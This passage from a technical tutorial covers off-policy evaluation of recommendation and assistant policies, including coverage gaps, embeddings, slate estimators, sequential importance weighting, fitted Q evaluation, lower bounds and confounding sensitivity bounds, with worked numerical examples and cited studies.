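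Analysts can also fill in the missing rewards with guesses, $\hat q(x,a)$. The bias is then the average error of the guesses, weighted by how often the target policy takes those actions. If a model predicts that videos satisfy 60% of customers, the estimate for the video plan is 0.07 + 0.54 = 0.61, 0.54 of which comes from the model. The doubly robust estimator does this automatically, because unsupported actions have no logged rewards to correct the model's predictions. A pessimistic analyst can instead fill in the lowest possible reward.

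The last option is to let the new policy take unsupported actions with a total probability of at most $\kappa$. The training algorithm enforces this limit by keeping the average weight close to 1. This option needs no reward model, and $\kappa$ limits the bias.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested these options on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, by simulating logs in which the logging policy never took some actions. Limiting the policy in this last way gave an accuracy of 88.4% when 43% of actions were unsupported and 84.7% when 81% were. (The paper labels these figures error rates, but they must be accuracies, because the selection method with full information has the highest ones.) The doubly robust method also did well, but got substantially worse when its reward model had fewer input features. Forbidding unsupported actions did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best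 action.

### Using records of similar actions

When the action set is large, many more actions appear rarely or never in the log. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) found that, in simulated logs of 10,000 records, the mean squared error of inverse propensity scoring grew more than 300-fold as the number of actions rose from 10 to 5,000.

They propose describing each action by an embedding, $e$, which is a list of features such as a film's genre and director. The weight then compares how often the two policies produce those features, whichever action they come from:

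$$w(x,e)=\frac{p(e\mid x,\pi)}{p(e\mid x,\pi_0)},\qquad p(e\mid x,\pi)=\sum_a p(e\mid x,a)\,\pi(a\mid x).$$

The toy example has three films. The target policy shows one of them 20% of the time, but the logging policy never showed it. Another film has an importance weight of 4. When the analyst weights by genre instead, the log covers all three genres and the largest weight is 1.5.

The estimate is unbiased if the logging policy could produce every embedding that the target policy might, and if an action affects the reward only through its embedding. Two films with the same features must therefore appeal equally to a given viewer, which is hard to confirm from the log. More detailed features make this more plausible, but features that identify each film exactly bring back the original weights and their variance. Leaving out some features can reduce the overall error even if it adds bias.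 In a simulation where all 20 features affected the reward, the error was lowest when the estimator ignored four of them.

Inverse propensity scoring had 1.38 times the mean squared error of the embedding method with 10 actions, and 12.38 times with 5,000. The advantage was less clear on real data. Saito and Joachims used 100,000 records of recommendations that ZOZOTOWN chose at random to estimate the value of another policy the store ran at the same time. The embedding method beat inverse propensity scoring in about 80% of resamples when SLOPE, the selection method described earlier, chose the features. When it used all the features, it did about as well as inverse propensity scoring.

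Good features are often hard to define by hand. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes them from the intermediate outputs of a reward model trained on the log. The method depends on whether that model has learned the differences between actions that matter to people.

### Ranked lists

When a service shows a ranked list, the action is the whole list. There are about $6\times10^{19}$ ways to choose and order ten documents out of 100, so the exact list that a new policy would show is unlikely to be in the log. Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*, assume that the expected reward of a list $s$ is a sum of contributions from its $\ell$ positions:

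$$q(x,s)=\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\phi_x(j,s_j).$$

A contribution can depend on the context, the position and the item there, but not on the other items. The analyst sees only the reward for the whole page. If the logging policy fills each position independently, the weight of a list becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\frac{\pi(s_j\mid x)}{\pi_0(s_j\mid x)}-\ell+1.$$

The case of two positions shows why. If their weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$ and their contributions are $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, the estimator averages $(w_1+w_2-1)(\phi_1+\phi_2)$. Since $w_1$ averages 1 and is independent of the second position, $w_1\phi_2$ has the same average as $\phi_2$. Likewise, $w_2\phi_1$ has the same average as $\phi_1$. The −1 contributes $-\phi_1-\phi_2$, which cancels these two terms on average and leaves $w_1\phi_1+w_2\phi_2$, whose average is the new policy's value.

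Suppose a page has five positions and the logging policy chose among ten items for each with equal probability. The new policy always shows one particular page. A logged page that matches it exactly has an ordinary weight of 100,000 but an additive weight of only 46. Partial matches also contribute under additive weighting, since a page that matches in one position has a weight of 6 rather than the ordinary weight of 0. With $\ell$ positions and $m$ candidate items for each, the number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to $\ell m$ for additive weighting, but exponentially with $\ell$ for ordinary weighting.

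Swaminathan and colleagues used the estimator to train a ranking system on 10 million simulated page-level rewards. The system scored 0.421 on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a ranking places relevant documents near the top. A similar system trained on 800,000 human judgements of individual documents scored 0.438, and random ranking scored 0.152. NDCG is exactly additive, which favoured the estimator. They also tested the estimator on 22,000 records from a real search engine, using two measures of user satisfaction that are not additive. Its error was consistently lower than inverse propensity scoring's, and lower than the direct method's once there was a moderate amount of data. Additivity is least plausible when items duplicate one another, since a second copy of the same news story adds little to a page.

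### New actions and logs without randomness

An evaluator who assumes that the effects of an action's features add up can estimate the value of an action that did not exist when the service collected the log. Suppose short formal replies satisfy 50% of customers, short casual ones 55% and long formal ones 65%. If the effects of length and tone add up, long casual replies should satisfy 70%. If customers dislike a casual tone in long replies, this prediction will be too high, and the evaluator can't detect the error from the log because it contains no long casual replies.

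Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, use this idea to train policies that can choose new items. They say the additive method needs a log that contains every value of every feature, but this isn't quite enough. A log with only short formal and long casual replies contains both lengths and both tones, yet an analyst couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of tone. Their own method lets a chosen group of features interact, if the log contains every combination within that group, and blends the result with a doubly robust estimate.

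A test of the method used KuaiRec, a data set containing nearly all the responses of 1,411 users to 3,327 videos, which made it possible to check choices that the training log did not contain. The method picked out promising new videos without lowering the average reward, or raising it much, compared with a doubly robust method that never chose new videos. A regression on video features and the purely additive method were no better than random at choosing among new videos.

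A logging policy with no randomness leaves almost all alternatives out of the log. If it always shows three items in the same order, the other five possible orders never appear. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, use the randomness in people's clicks instead. They weight the reward that follows a click, such as a purchase, by the probability of a click on that item under the new ranking divided by its probability under the old one. This works if every relevant item had some chance of a click and the reward after a click does not depend on the rest of the list. It may fail if shoppers who scroll down to find a product are keener to buy it than those who click on it at the top. The analyst must also predict click probabilities for rankings that nobody has seen, which requires extrapolation.

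Evaluators can also ask experts or a language model what would have happened under a different action. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) uses such answers only to improve the reward model in a doubly robust estimator, where real rewards can correct the model's errors. Choosing carefully which answers to buy reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% in a simulated clinical task and 10.77% in an education task, compared with buying none. The correction still requires coverage, so this approach helps with rare actions but can't correct wrong answers about actions that never appear in the log.

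### Designing the logging policy

A service that expects to evaluate new policies later can prepare by randomising some of its choices and recording the propensities. How much it should randomise depends on the policies it wants to evaluate. The table shows inverse propensity scoring results for the help assistant's new policy, which sends long replies 80% of the time and has a value of 0.66. The logs each contain 1,000 questions and differ in their proportion of long replies.

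| Long replies in the log | Average estimate | Standard error | Satisfied customers during logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.043 | 540 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.022 | 600 |
| 83% | 0.66 | 0.015 | 665 |
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.021 | 690 |
| 100% | 0.56 | 0.012 | 700 |

The 83% comes from a formula in which Douglas and colleagues make each action's logging probability proportional to $\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{q(x,a)}$. This minimises the variance of inverse propensity scoring when rewards are 0 or 1. It reflects what they call the reward–coverage trade-off. An action needs many records if the target policy takes it often, but also if it often succeeds, because each success adds its full weight to the estimate. In their example, one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. To evaluate a policy that takes the better action 90% of the time, the service should choose that action 96% of the time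 when collecting the log. If the policy takes the better action only 10% of the time, the service should choose it 25% of the time.

The formula requires success rates that the company does not yet know. Douglas and colleagues show that if the company knows only the target policy, running that policy is the safest way to collect data. If it knows neither the target policy nor the success rates, choosing uniformly at random gives the smallest worst-case error, but this is very inefficient with a large catalogue. They simulated 10,000 items and a target policy that chose among the best ten. Logging a policy that chose among the ten items with the highest predicted rewards gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 records as uniform logging did from 100,000.

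Such a narrow log omits any good item that the predictions missed, and the resulting bias does not shrink as the log grows. The best number of items to include therefore increases with the amount of data. For a target policy that chose among the top 200 of 100,000 items, the best log covered 181 items with 1,000 records and 249 items with 100,000 records. Douglas and colleagues also show that including an action is sure to reduce the error, compared with never showing it, if it is shown often enough to expect about one success. For example, an item with a 5% click rate in a context that occurs 1,000 times meets this condition if it is shown there at least 2% of the time.

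Where recording full propensities is impractical, Athey and colleagues propose recording one item the system could have shown but did not, along with its probability relative to the item shown. A chatbot's operator could generate a second reply without sending it, which would roughly double the computation used to generate replies in those conversations. An analyst can use these records to estimate the effect of a feature such as friendliness as the current system produces it, which is a narrower task than estimating the value of an arbitrary new policy.

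Randomisation gives some people the worse action. If the company already suspected that long replies were better, moving from 100% to 95% long replies would remove the bias in the table, but about ten fewer customers in every 1,000 would be satisfied. Randomising less often does not necessarily reduce the total harm. When a service shows random lists to a share $\varepsilon$ of its users and otherwise follows its usual policy, the error bound that Swaminathan and colleagues derive is proportional to $\sqrt{\ell m/(\varepsilon n)}$, where $n$ is the number of records. If the service halves $\varepsilon$, it needs twice as many records for the same bound, so the same number of people see a random list. It can reduce the harm to each of them by randomising only among options it already considers reasonable, but it then learns nothing about the options it leaves out.

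## Evaluating policies over long interactions

So far the help assistant has answered one question per customer. In a conversation, a new policy changes the situations the assistant faces as well as its replies to them, so the importance weight has to cover the whole trajectory. With the steps numbered from 1 to $H$, it is

$$w_{1:H}=\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_0}(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x_t)}.$$

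Customers respond to a given reply the same way under either policy, so the probabilities of their responses cancel, leaving a product of one-step weights. Multiplying each conversation's total reward by this product and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate without a model of customer behavior, but the estimate has high variance.

### The horizon problem

Suppose the logging policy chose between two replies with equal probability at every step, and the target policy is deterministic, so it always picks the same reply in a given context. Each step has a weight of 2 if the logged reply matches the target policy's choice and 0 if it does not, so a single mismatch gives the whole conversation a weight of zero. A ten-step conversation matches throughout with probability $1/2^{10}$. Of a million such conversations, about 977 match, each with a weight of 1,024. Of a million twenty-step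 conversations, about one matches. There is a 39% chance that none does, in which case the estimate is zero however good the target policy is. This happens even though the logging policy covers both replies at every step.

The same problem arises when the policies overlap more. If 20% of the replies in the help assistant's log are long and the new policy sends 80% long replies, the average squared weight is 3.25 for one reply and about 131,000 for ten. A million logged ten-reply conversations are then about as informative as eight from a live test. Calculating the effective sample size from the log would usually give a higher figure, around 40, because conversations with ten long replies have the largest weight and there is a 90% chance that the log contains none.

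*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. The problem is even worse for a language model if each token counts as an action.

### Per-decision importance sampling

A reply cannot change a rating that the customer has already given. Per-decision importance sampling, which goes back to Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, therefore weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point:

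$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\,w_{1:t}^{(i)}\,r_t^{(i)}.$$

The estimate stays unbiased because the omitted weights average 1.

To see how much this helps, suppose customers rate every reply 1 or 0 and are either calm or frustrated at each turn:

| Mood | Satisfied by a short reply | Satisfied by a long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50% | 70% |
| Frustrated | 20% | 40% |

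Suppose all customers start calm. At the next turn, 80% are calm after a long reply and 60% after a short one. The logging policy chose between the two lengths with equal probability, and the new policy always sends long replies. Calm customers give a long reply an expected rating of 0.7, and the others give it 0.4. The new policy's expected rating is therefore 0.7 on the first reply and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 on each later one, or 6.46 in total over ten replies (with $\gamma=1$).

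With a million logged conversations, the standard error for this total is 0.21 with whole-trajectory weights and 0.054 with per-decision weights. Per-decision weighting estimates the first rating from half a million conversations and the second from a quarter of a million, but the tenth from only about 977. For twenty replies, where the true value is 12.86, the standard errors are 13 and 1.7. Per-decision weighting delays the problem by a few steps. It gives no benefit if customers rate only the conversation as a whole, because the single reward then comes after all the choices.

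### The sequential doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator for single decisions uses a reward model to reduce the variance from large weights. For sequences, the model has to predict the total reward from the current step onwards. Let $Q(x,a)$ be the total reward expected from context $x$ onwards if the assistant takes action $a$ now and follows the target policy afterwards. Let $\hat Q$ be the model's prediction of $Q$, and let $\hat V(x)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\hat Q(x,a)$.

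Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that an evaluator can treat each step as a separate single-decision problem, whose "reward" is the step's own reward plus the estimate for the rest of the trajectory. Applying the single-decision formula at the last step and working backwards gives, for one trajectory,

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V(x_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}w_{1:t}\big[r_t+\gamma\hat V(x_{t+1})-\hat Q(x_t,a_t)\big],$$

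with $\hat V(x_{H+1})=0$. The term in brackets is the surprise at step $t$, meaning the difference between what the model expected before the reply and what it expects once the rating and the customer's next message are in. As with single decisions, correct propensities and a model fitted to separate data keep the estimate unbiased, and a good model reduces its variance.

Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimator on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They used 5,000 runs of 100 steps, with each action chosen at random from three options. With a suitable split of the data between fitting the model and correcting it, the estimator was more accurate than per-decision weighting applied to all the data, for all four target policies. On a second simulated task, self-normalised per-decision weights were as accurate as the doubly robust estimator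 for two of the four policies.

A third test used a simulator fitted to records of a charity's 22-step exchanges with potential donors. The most accurate method was a variant that assumes the fitted model of how donors' states change is exact. The test favored this variant because Jiang and Li had fitted that part of the model in the same way as the simulator.

Even a perfect model leaves some variance, because customers' moods and ratings are partly random and the estimator multiplies that randomness by the trajectory weights. In the customer example, the standard error with perfect predictions is 0.021 for ten replies and 0.68 for twenty. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can achieve lower variance without an assumption about how the past affects the future.

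### Fitted Q evaluation

The usual assumption is the Markov property. It holds if the recorded context, which reinforcement learning researchers call the state, contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. The $Q$-function then satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid x')\,Q(x',a')\;\Big|\;x,a\Big],$$

where $x'$ is the next state. The reward expected from now on is this step's reward plus the reward expected from the next state on. Each side contains the unknown function $Q$, but a single logged step supplies all the data the equation involves: a state, an action, a reward and a next state.

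Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, turned this into a simple procedure, fitted Q evaluation:

1. Start with any guess $Q_0$, such as zero everywhere.
2. For every logged step, compute a target $y=r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid x')\,Q_{k-1}(x',a')$, using the previous guess.
3. Fit a regression that predicts $y$ from the state and action, and call it $Q_k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $K$ rounds, then average the final predictions over the opening states, using the target policy's actions.

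In the customer example, the first round gives a long reply a value of 0.7 with a calm customer and 0.4 with a frustrated one. The second round adds the 0.64 expected from the next reply, which gives 1.34 and 1.04. Each round includes one more future reply, and the tenth gives 6.46 for a calm customer. The regression uses all of the log's long replies, about five million, whatever the assistant sent earlier or later in the same conversation, and it requires no propensities.

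Le and colleagues bound the error by the sum of two parts. The first combines the regression's sampling error with the model's inability to represent the targets, and it grows with the mismatch between the log and the states that other policies might reach. The second comes from stopping after $K$ rounds and shrinks exponentially as $K$ increases. A factor of $\gamma^{1/2}/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$ multiplies both parts. This factor is about 30 when $\gamma=0.9$ and 995 when $\gamma=0.99$, so the guarantee becomes very loose when distant rewards matter.

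In their experiments, fitted Q evaluation did about as well as the best doubly robust estimators on a small grid world. It was much more accurate than they were on a car-racing game, where the state was an image and an episode could last 1,000 steps. The method suits simulators like these because the state on the screen contains nearly everything that determines the next one, which isn't guaranteed in logs of human interactions.

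The regression's settings are also hard to choose because, as Uehara and colleagues note, there is no natural way to cross-validate the regression. An analyst can test an ordinary regression on held-out data, but here each round's targets depend on the previous round's estimate, and no record contains the true $Q$.

### Visit ratios

Two customers in the same state get different trajectory weights if the assistant sent them different replies earlier. Under the Markov property, those earlier replies no longer matter, so the evaluator can give both customers the average trajectory weight of everyone who reached that state. This average equals the visit ratio, which is the probability of the state under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy.

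In the example, 80% of customers would be calm at the second turn under the new policy, compared with 70% in the log. The visit ratio is therefore 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 for calm customers and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for frustrated ones. Multiplying these ratios by the weight of 2 for a long reply gives 2.29 and 1.33. These weights are the same at the tenth turn as at the second, but the trajectory weight grows to 1,024 by the tenth.

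Liu and colleagues developed the idea for interactions with no fixed end, using the long-run share of time in each state. They illustrate it with a circle of positions. The logging policy usually moves clockwise, and the target policy moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Trajectory weights become useless after many moves. But both policies visit every position equally often, so every visit ratio is 1 and the evaluator needs only the weight of the current move.

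Finding the ratios is the difficult part. They depend on how people respond, so an analyst doesn't know them even when the log contains every propensity. Liu and colleagues use a balance condition: the weighted number of arrivals in a state must equal the weighted number of visits to it. For a long-run average reward, the correct ratio $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\rho(x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}-\rho(x')\Big)f(x')\Big]=0$$

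for every function $f$ of the next state. Their algorithm searches for the ratio whose worst imbalance, over a large set of functions $f$, is smallest. This requires the logging policy to visit every state the target policy would visit, and the set of functions must be rich enough to expose the errors that matter. Liu and colleagues show that it is enough, for estimating a policy's value, if the set includes the policy's true value function.

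*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) replaces the products $w_{1:t}$ in the sequential doubly robust formula with visit ratios. The resulting value estimate is correct in large samples if either the ratios or the $Q$-function is correct. If the estimates of both improve fast enough as the log grows, the value estimate also reaches the smallest error that large-sample theory allows for a Markov process.

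These are the standard errors for the customer example with a million conversations:

| Method | 10 replies (value 6.46) | 20 replies (value 12.86) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory weights | 0.21 | 13 |
| Per-decision weights | 0.054 | 1.7 |
| Sequential doubly robust, perfect predictions | 0.021 | 0.68 |
| Visit ratios, known exactly | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Doubly robust with visit ratios, both exact | 0.002 | 0.003 |

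### What the state has to contain

The gain in the last two rows depends on recording customers' moods. If the log omits them, fitted Q evaluation pools calm and frustrated customers. After the first reply, long replies satisfied 61% of customers in the log but would satisfy 64% under the new policy, because the logging policy left more people frustrated. The estimate for ten replies therefore converges to 6.19 instead of 6.46. Visit ratios lead to the same error. Trajectory weights, per-decision weights and the sequential doubly robust estimator remain unbiased. Leaving out mood breaks the Markov property because earlier replies affect mood, which affects later ratings. This happens even though mood is not a confounder here, since the software chose the length of each reply at random without regard to mood.

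Real conversations carry many such traces. A customer may have already tried the suggested fix or lost trust after a wrong answer. The state can be expanded to include the whole history, but Uehara and colleagues show that the visit ratio then becomes the trajectory weight again, because everyone with the same history has the same trajectory weight and averaging changes nothing. Fitted Q evaluation can still use the full history, but it then relies on a model to generalise correctly between conversations that are never identical.

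The analyst wants a summary of each person's history that is short enough that many people have the same one, but complete enough to predict what they do next. Researchers who reduce a sepsis patient's record to a handful of measurements face the same trade-off. Statistical tests can detect some failures of the Markov property in a log, but Uehara and colleagues warn that an inconclusive test undermines the confidence intervals that rely on it.

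### A lower bound despite good features and coverage

Real problems have too many states to average one by one, so evaluators describe states with features and fit a formula. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that the $Q$-function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that the logged data vary as evenly as possible in every direction of the feature space. These favourable conditions make ordinary regression accurate with a modest amount of data when there is only one decision. For $H$ steps, however, they prove that any method may need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to estimate a policy's value even roughly.

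The proof constructs a hard case in which each step has $m=d/2$ ordinary states, which the log covers evenly, and one special state, where the log never records an action. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by $\sqrt m$. All the ordinary states have the same value under the relevant action, so under the linear formula the special state's value is $\sqrt m$ times theirs. One of the two actions leads from an ordinary state to the next step's special state, so this multiplication repeats at every step. The ordinary states give no reward until the last step, where the reward is 1 or −1 with a tiny mean $r_0$. The target policy starts in the special state, and its value is $r_0\,m^{H/2}$.

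With eight features and ten steps, $m=4$ and the multiplier is 1,024. The only evidence in the log that separates a policy worth 0 from one worth 1 is then whether the final reward averages 0 or about 0.001. Detecting that difference takes on the order of a million records, or about a trillion with twenty steps. Regression gives an unbiased estimate because the linear formula is exactly right, but the estimate's error doubles with each step backwards.

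This seems to contradict the efficiency results that Uehara and colleagues review, which concern the smallest large-sample error that a well-behaved estimator can achieve. Without the Markov property, the variance is at least proportional to $C^H$, where $C$ exceeds 1 if the policies differ. With the property, it is at most $C'R_{\max}^2H^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $C'$ the largest combined weight for a state and action. If the process also follows the same rules over time, even one very long trajectory can be enough, which matters for health apps that follow a few patients through many decisions.

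The two sets of results use different notions of coverage. The polynomial bound requires $C'$ to be finite, but in the hard case the target policy begins in a state where the log contains no actions, so the weight there is infinite. The log covers the special state's features but not the state itself, because it includes only the ordinary features that make up the special state's features. An evaluator who relies on features alone extrapolates at every step.

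An efficiency bound describes the error that remains once the log is large enough for the estimates of $Q$ and the visit ratios to be close to the truth. It does not give the number of records needed to reach that point, for which Wang and colleagues give a lower bound. In the customer example, few records are needed because there are only two moods and two replies.

Wang and colleagues identify two conditions under which regression works. One is that the log is already close to what the target policy would produce. The other is completeness, which requires that putting any function from the model class into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a function that is also in the class. The hard case violates completeness because the true $Q$ is linear but the targets computed from a slightly wrong guess are not. Uehara and colleagues point out that a richer model does not necessarily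 help, because each added function brings new targets that the class must also contain.

A condition of this kind is needed even when visit ratios are required to be finite. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that good coverage of the states themselves and a model class that contains the true function are not enough for efficient learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (2024) extends the exponential lower bound for evaluation to logs produced by a single policy, as a real service's logs might be.

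More favourable results add assumptions or use more of the log. Uehara and colleagues cite a guarantee that, instead of completeness, assumes that a second model class contains the true visit ratios. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) shows that efficient learning is possible from complete trajectories, instead of separate steps, if the log covers the states well and every policy's $Q$-function is linear in the features. If only the target policy's $Q$-function is linear, evaluation can still need exponentially many trajectories. Evaluators cannot verify any of these conditions on the true functions from a log of conversations.

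## Confounding by facts the log does not record

Unlike the software in the last example, human staff would notice a customer's mood and adapt their replies to it. If the log does not record mood, mood becomes a confounder that can bias all the standard estimators, no matter how long the log is.

Suppose human staff take over from the help assistant. Half of the customers are experts, and 80% of experts are satisfied whatever reply they get. The other half are novices, and 40% of them are satisfied whatever reply they get. Reply length makes no difference to anyone, so every policy has a value of 0.60. But staff can tell the two groups apart, and they send long replies to 80% of experts and 20% of novices:

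| Customers | Long replies | Satisfied | Short replies | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 experts | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| 500 novices | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 360 | 500 | 240 |

If the log omits expertise, the analyst has only the bottom row. Half of the replies were long, so the estimated propensity is 0.5, and each long reply gets a weight of 2 when evaluating a policy of always sending long replies. The estimate is 2 × 360/1,000 = 0.72. The estimate for always sending short replies is 0.48, so the company would expect a gain of 24 percentage points from switching from short to long replies, although the switch would have no effect. If the log recorded expertise, the weights for long replies would be 1.25 for experts and 5 for novices, and the estimate for always sending long replies would be (1.25 × 320 + 5 × 40)/1,000 = 0.60.

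The usual checks do not reveal the confounding. The average weight is exactly 1 and the effective sample size is 500. A reward model trained on the log predicts 72% satisfaction for long replies, which is accurate on held-out records, so the direct method also gives 0.72. The doubly robust estimator gives 0.72 too, because the missing fact makes both the propensities and the reward model wrong.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, point out that no one can verify from the data that confounding is absent, because each person's outcomes under the actions not taken are missing. The bias can make a drug look worse than it is if doctors give it to sicker patients, or better than it is for most people if doctors give it only to those it suits.

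### A reversal in Bing's data

Bottou and colleagues found a similar pattern at Bing while considering the click model described earlier, which would use the top ad to predict clicks on the second. From three hours of traffic, they picked 2,000 pages whose top ad had a predicted click probability below 0.15, and 2,000 whose top ad was at or above that level. These are the click rates on the second ad, for all pages and then split by the second ad's own predicted click probability:

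| Top ad's prediction | All pages | Second ad's prediction low | Second ad's prediction high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Overall, people clicked more on the second ad when it appeared below a strong top ad. But they clicked less on it below a strong top ad when pages where the second ad's own click prediction was high were compared separately from pages where it was low. The overall result is reversed because that prediction was high on 25% of the pages with a strong top ad, but on only 9% of the others. Bottou and colleagues think the most likely cause is the searcher's intention, since people who want to buy something click more on ads in every position. If both groups had the same mix of pages, the second ad's click rate would be 7.3% on pages with a weak top ad and 6.6% on pages with a strong one.

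These samples are too small to show that strong top ads take clicks from the ads below them. The differences within the columns are 0.3 and 2.5 points, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 3.2. Even the overall difference of 1.3 points has a standard error of 0.8. More pages would reduce the noise but might still give the wrong answer, because the prediction for the second ad is only a rough measure of intention. Bottou and colleagues warn that unknown confounders might reverse the conclusion again.

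### Why recorded propensities help

A random draw is unrelated to every fact about a customer, known or unknown, except those that set its probabilities. Software can safely use an unlogged fact if it logs the probability it used. If software identified experts and sent them long replies 80% of the time, its log would contain propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 but no record of expertise, and inverse propensity scoring would give the correct 0.60. The direct method would still give 0.72, and inverse propensity scoring would too if the analyst replaced the recorded propensities with estimates from the logged context.

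This protection disappears if something overrides the draw. Suppose a business rule sends every premium customer a long reply, but the log records the probability from before the rule applied. The logged propensities are then wrong for premium customers, who may be easier or harder to satisfy than others. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) note in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that even automated policies at technology firms depend on unlogged features.

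Human choices provide no such protection. Clinicians act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, and hospital records rarely capture either. Users who choose their own chatbot, or decide whether to rate a reply, also act on unlogged facts. Kallus and Zhou cite eBay, where search advertising looked effective until a randomised trial showed otherwise. The earlier analysis of search records had not accounted for users' intentions or loyalty.

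The paired logging that Athey and colleagues propose also avoids this confounding. Its estimate of a feature's effect is valid even if unlogged facts influenced both the person's preferences and the replies the system considered.

### Bounding the effect of a missing fact

If the missing fact is unrecoverable, an analyst can calculate how strong its influence would have to be to change the conclusion. Kallus and Zhou use a model that limits how far the true propensity $p^*$ can be from the propensity $\hat p$ estimated from the log:

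$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{p^*/(1-p^*)}{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}\le\Gamma.$$

With $\Gamma=1$ there is no confounding. In the worked case, the odds of a long reply are 4 to 1 for experts and 1 to 4 for novices, while the log suggests even odds, so $\Gamma=4$ is enough. (Formally, Kallus and Zhou define $p^*$ by the outcome the action would bring, which can only reduce the $\Gamma$ required.)

The inverse of each true propensity then lies between $1+(1/\hat p-1)/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma(1/\hat p-1)$. With $\hat p=0.5$ and $\Gamma=2$, that means between 1.5 and 3. In the worst case for long replies, every satisfied customer has the smallest weight and every dissatisfied one has the largest. The self-normalised estimate is then 1.5 × 360/(1.5 × 360 + 3 × 140) = 0.56. Reversing the weights gives the upper limit:

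| $\Gamma$ | Always long | Always short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 to 0.79 | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.32 to 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.39 to 0.91 | 0.19 to 0.79 |

The apparent advantage of long replies persists until $\Gamma$ reaches about 1.67, where the two ranges meet. Analysts cannot tell from the log whether the real confounding is stronger than that, because it depends on how staff work. They can compare the missing fact with recorded ones, for example by asking whether expertise could plausibly affect the odds as much as age does. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) still describes the choice of $\Gamma$ as unresolved.

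The ranges are also wider than necessary. The worst-case weights for $\Gamma=2$ add up to 960, but the inverses of the true propensities should add up to about 1,000, the number of customers. Requiring the weights to match that total raises the lower limit from 0.56 to 0.58. *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) explains that earlier methods based on linear programming, including Kallus and Zhou's, were overly conservative, and builds on a later result that gives the tightest possible limit.

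Kallus and Zhou use the bounds to choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current medical care. If $\Gamma$ is large enough to cover the real confounding, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the log grows.

Kallus and Zhou tested their robust method on hormone replacement therapy, a well-known case of confounding. In the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, women who took the therapy had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomised trial, the therapy group had so much more heart disease that the researchers stopped that arm early. One explanation is that women who chose the therapy had healthier habits. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 observational records and evaluated them on 13,594 trial participants. Ordinary methods produced harmful policies,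 while the robust method avoided the harm and improved on treating no one. The outcome was blood pressure with an artificial bonus for treatment, so the results are evidence about the method, not about whom to treat.

### Confounding at one step and at every step

Namkoong and colleagues show that weak confounding can ruin an evaluation if it affects every decision in a sequence. Their $\Gamma$ limits the ratio between the odds of a given action for two people with the same recorded history, so it would be 16 for experts and novices. In their example, the outcome is good or bad with equal probability whatever anyone does. In a version of this example for the help assistant with $\Gamma=2$, staff would send a long reply at each turn with probability 0.59 to customers who will end up satisfied and 0.41 to the others.

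After one reply, the estimate for always sending long replies is 0.59 instead of 0.50. After $H$ replies it is

$$\frac{\Gamma^{H/2}}{1+\Gamma^{H/2}},$$

which is 0.97 for ten replies. The estimate for always sending short replies is 0.03. An unlimited supply of data would give the same two numbers.

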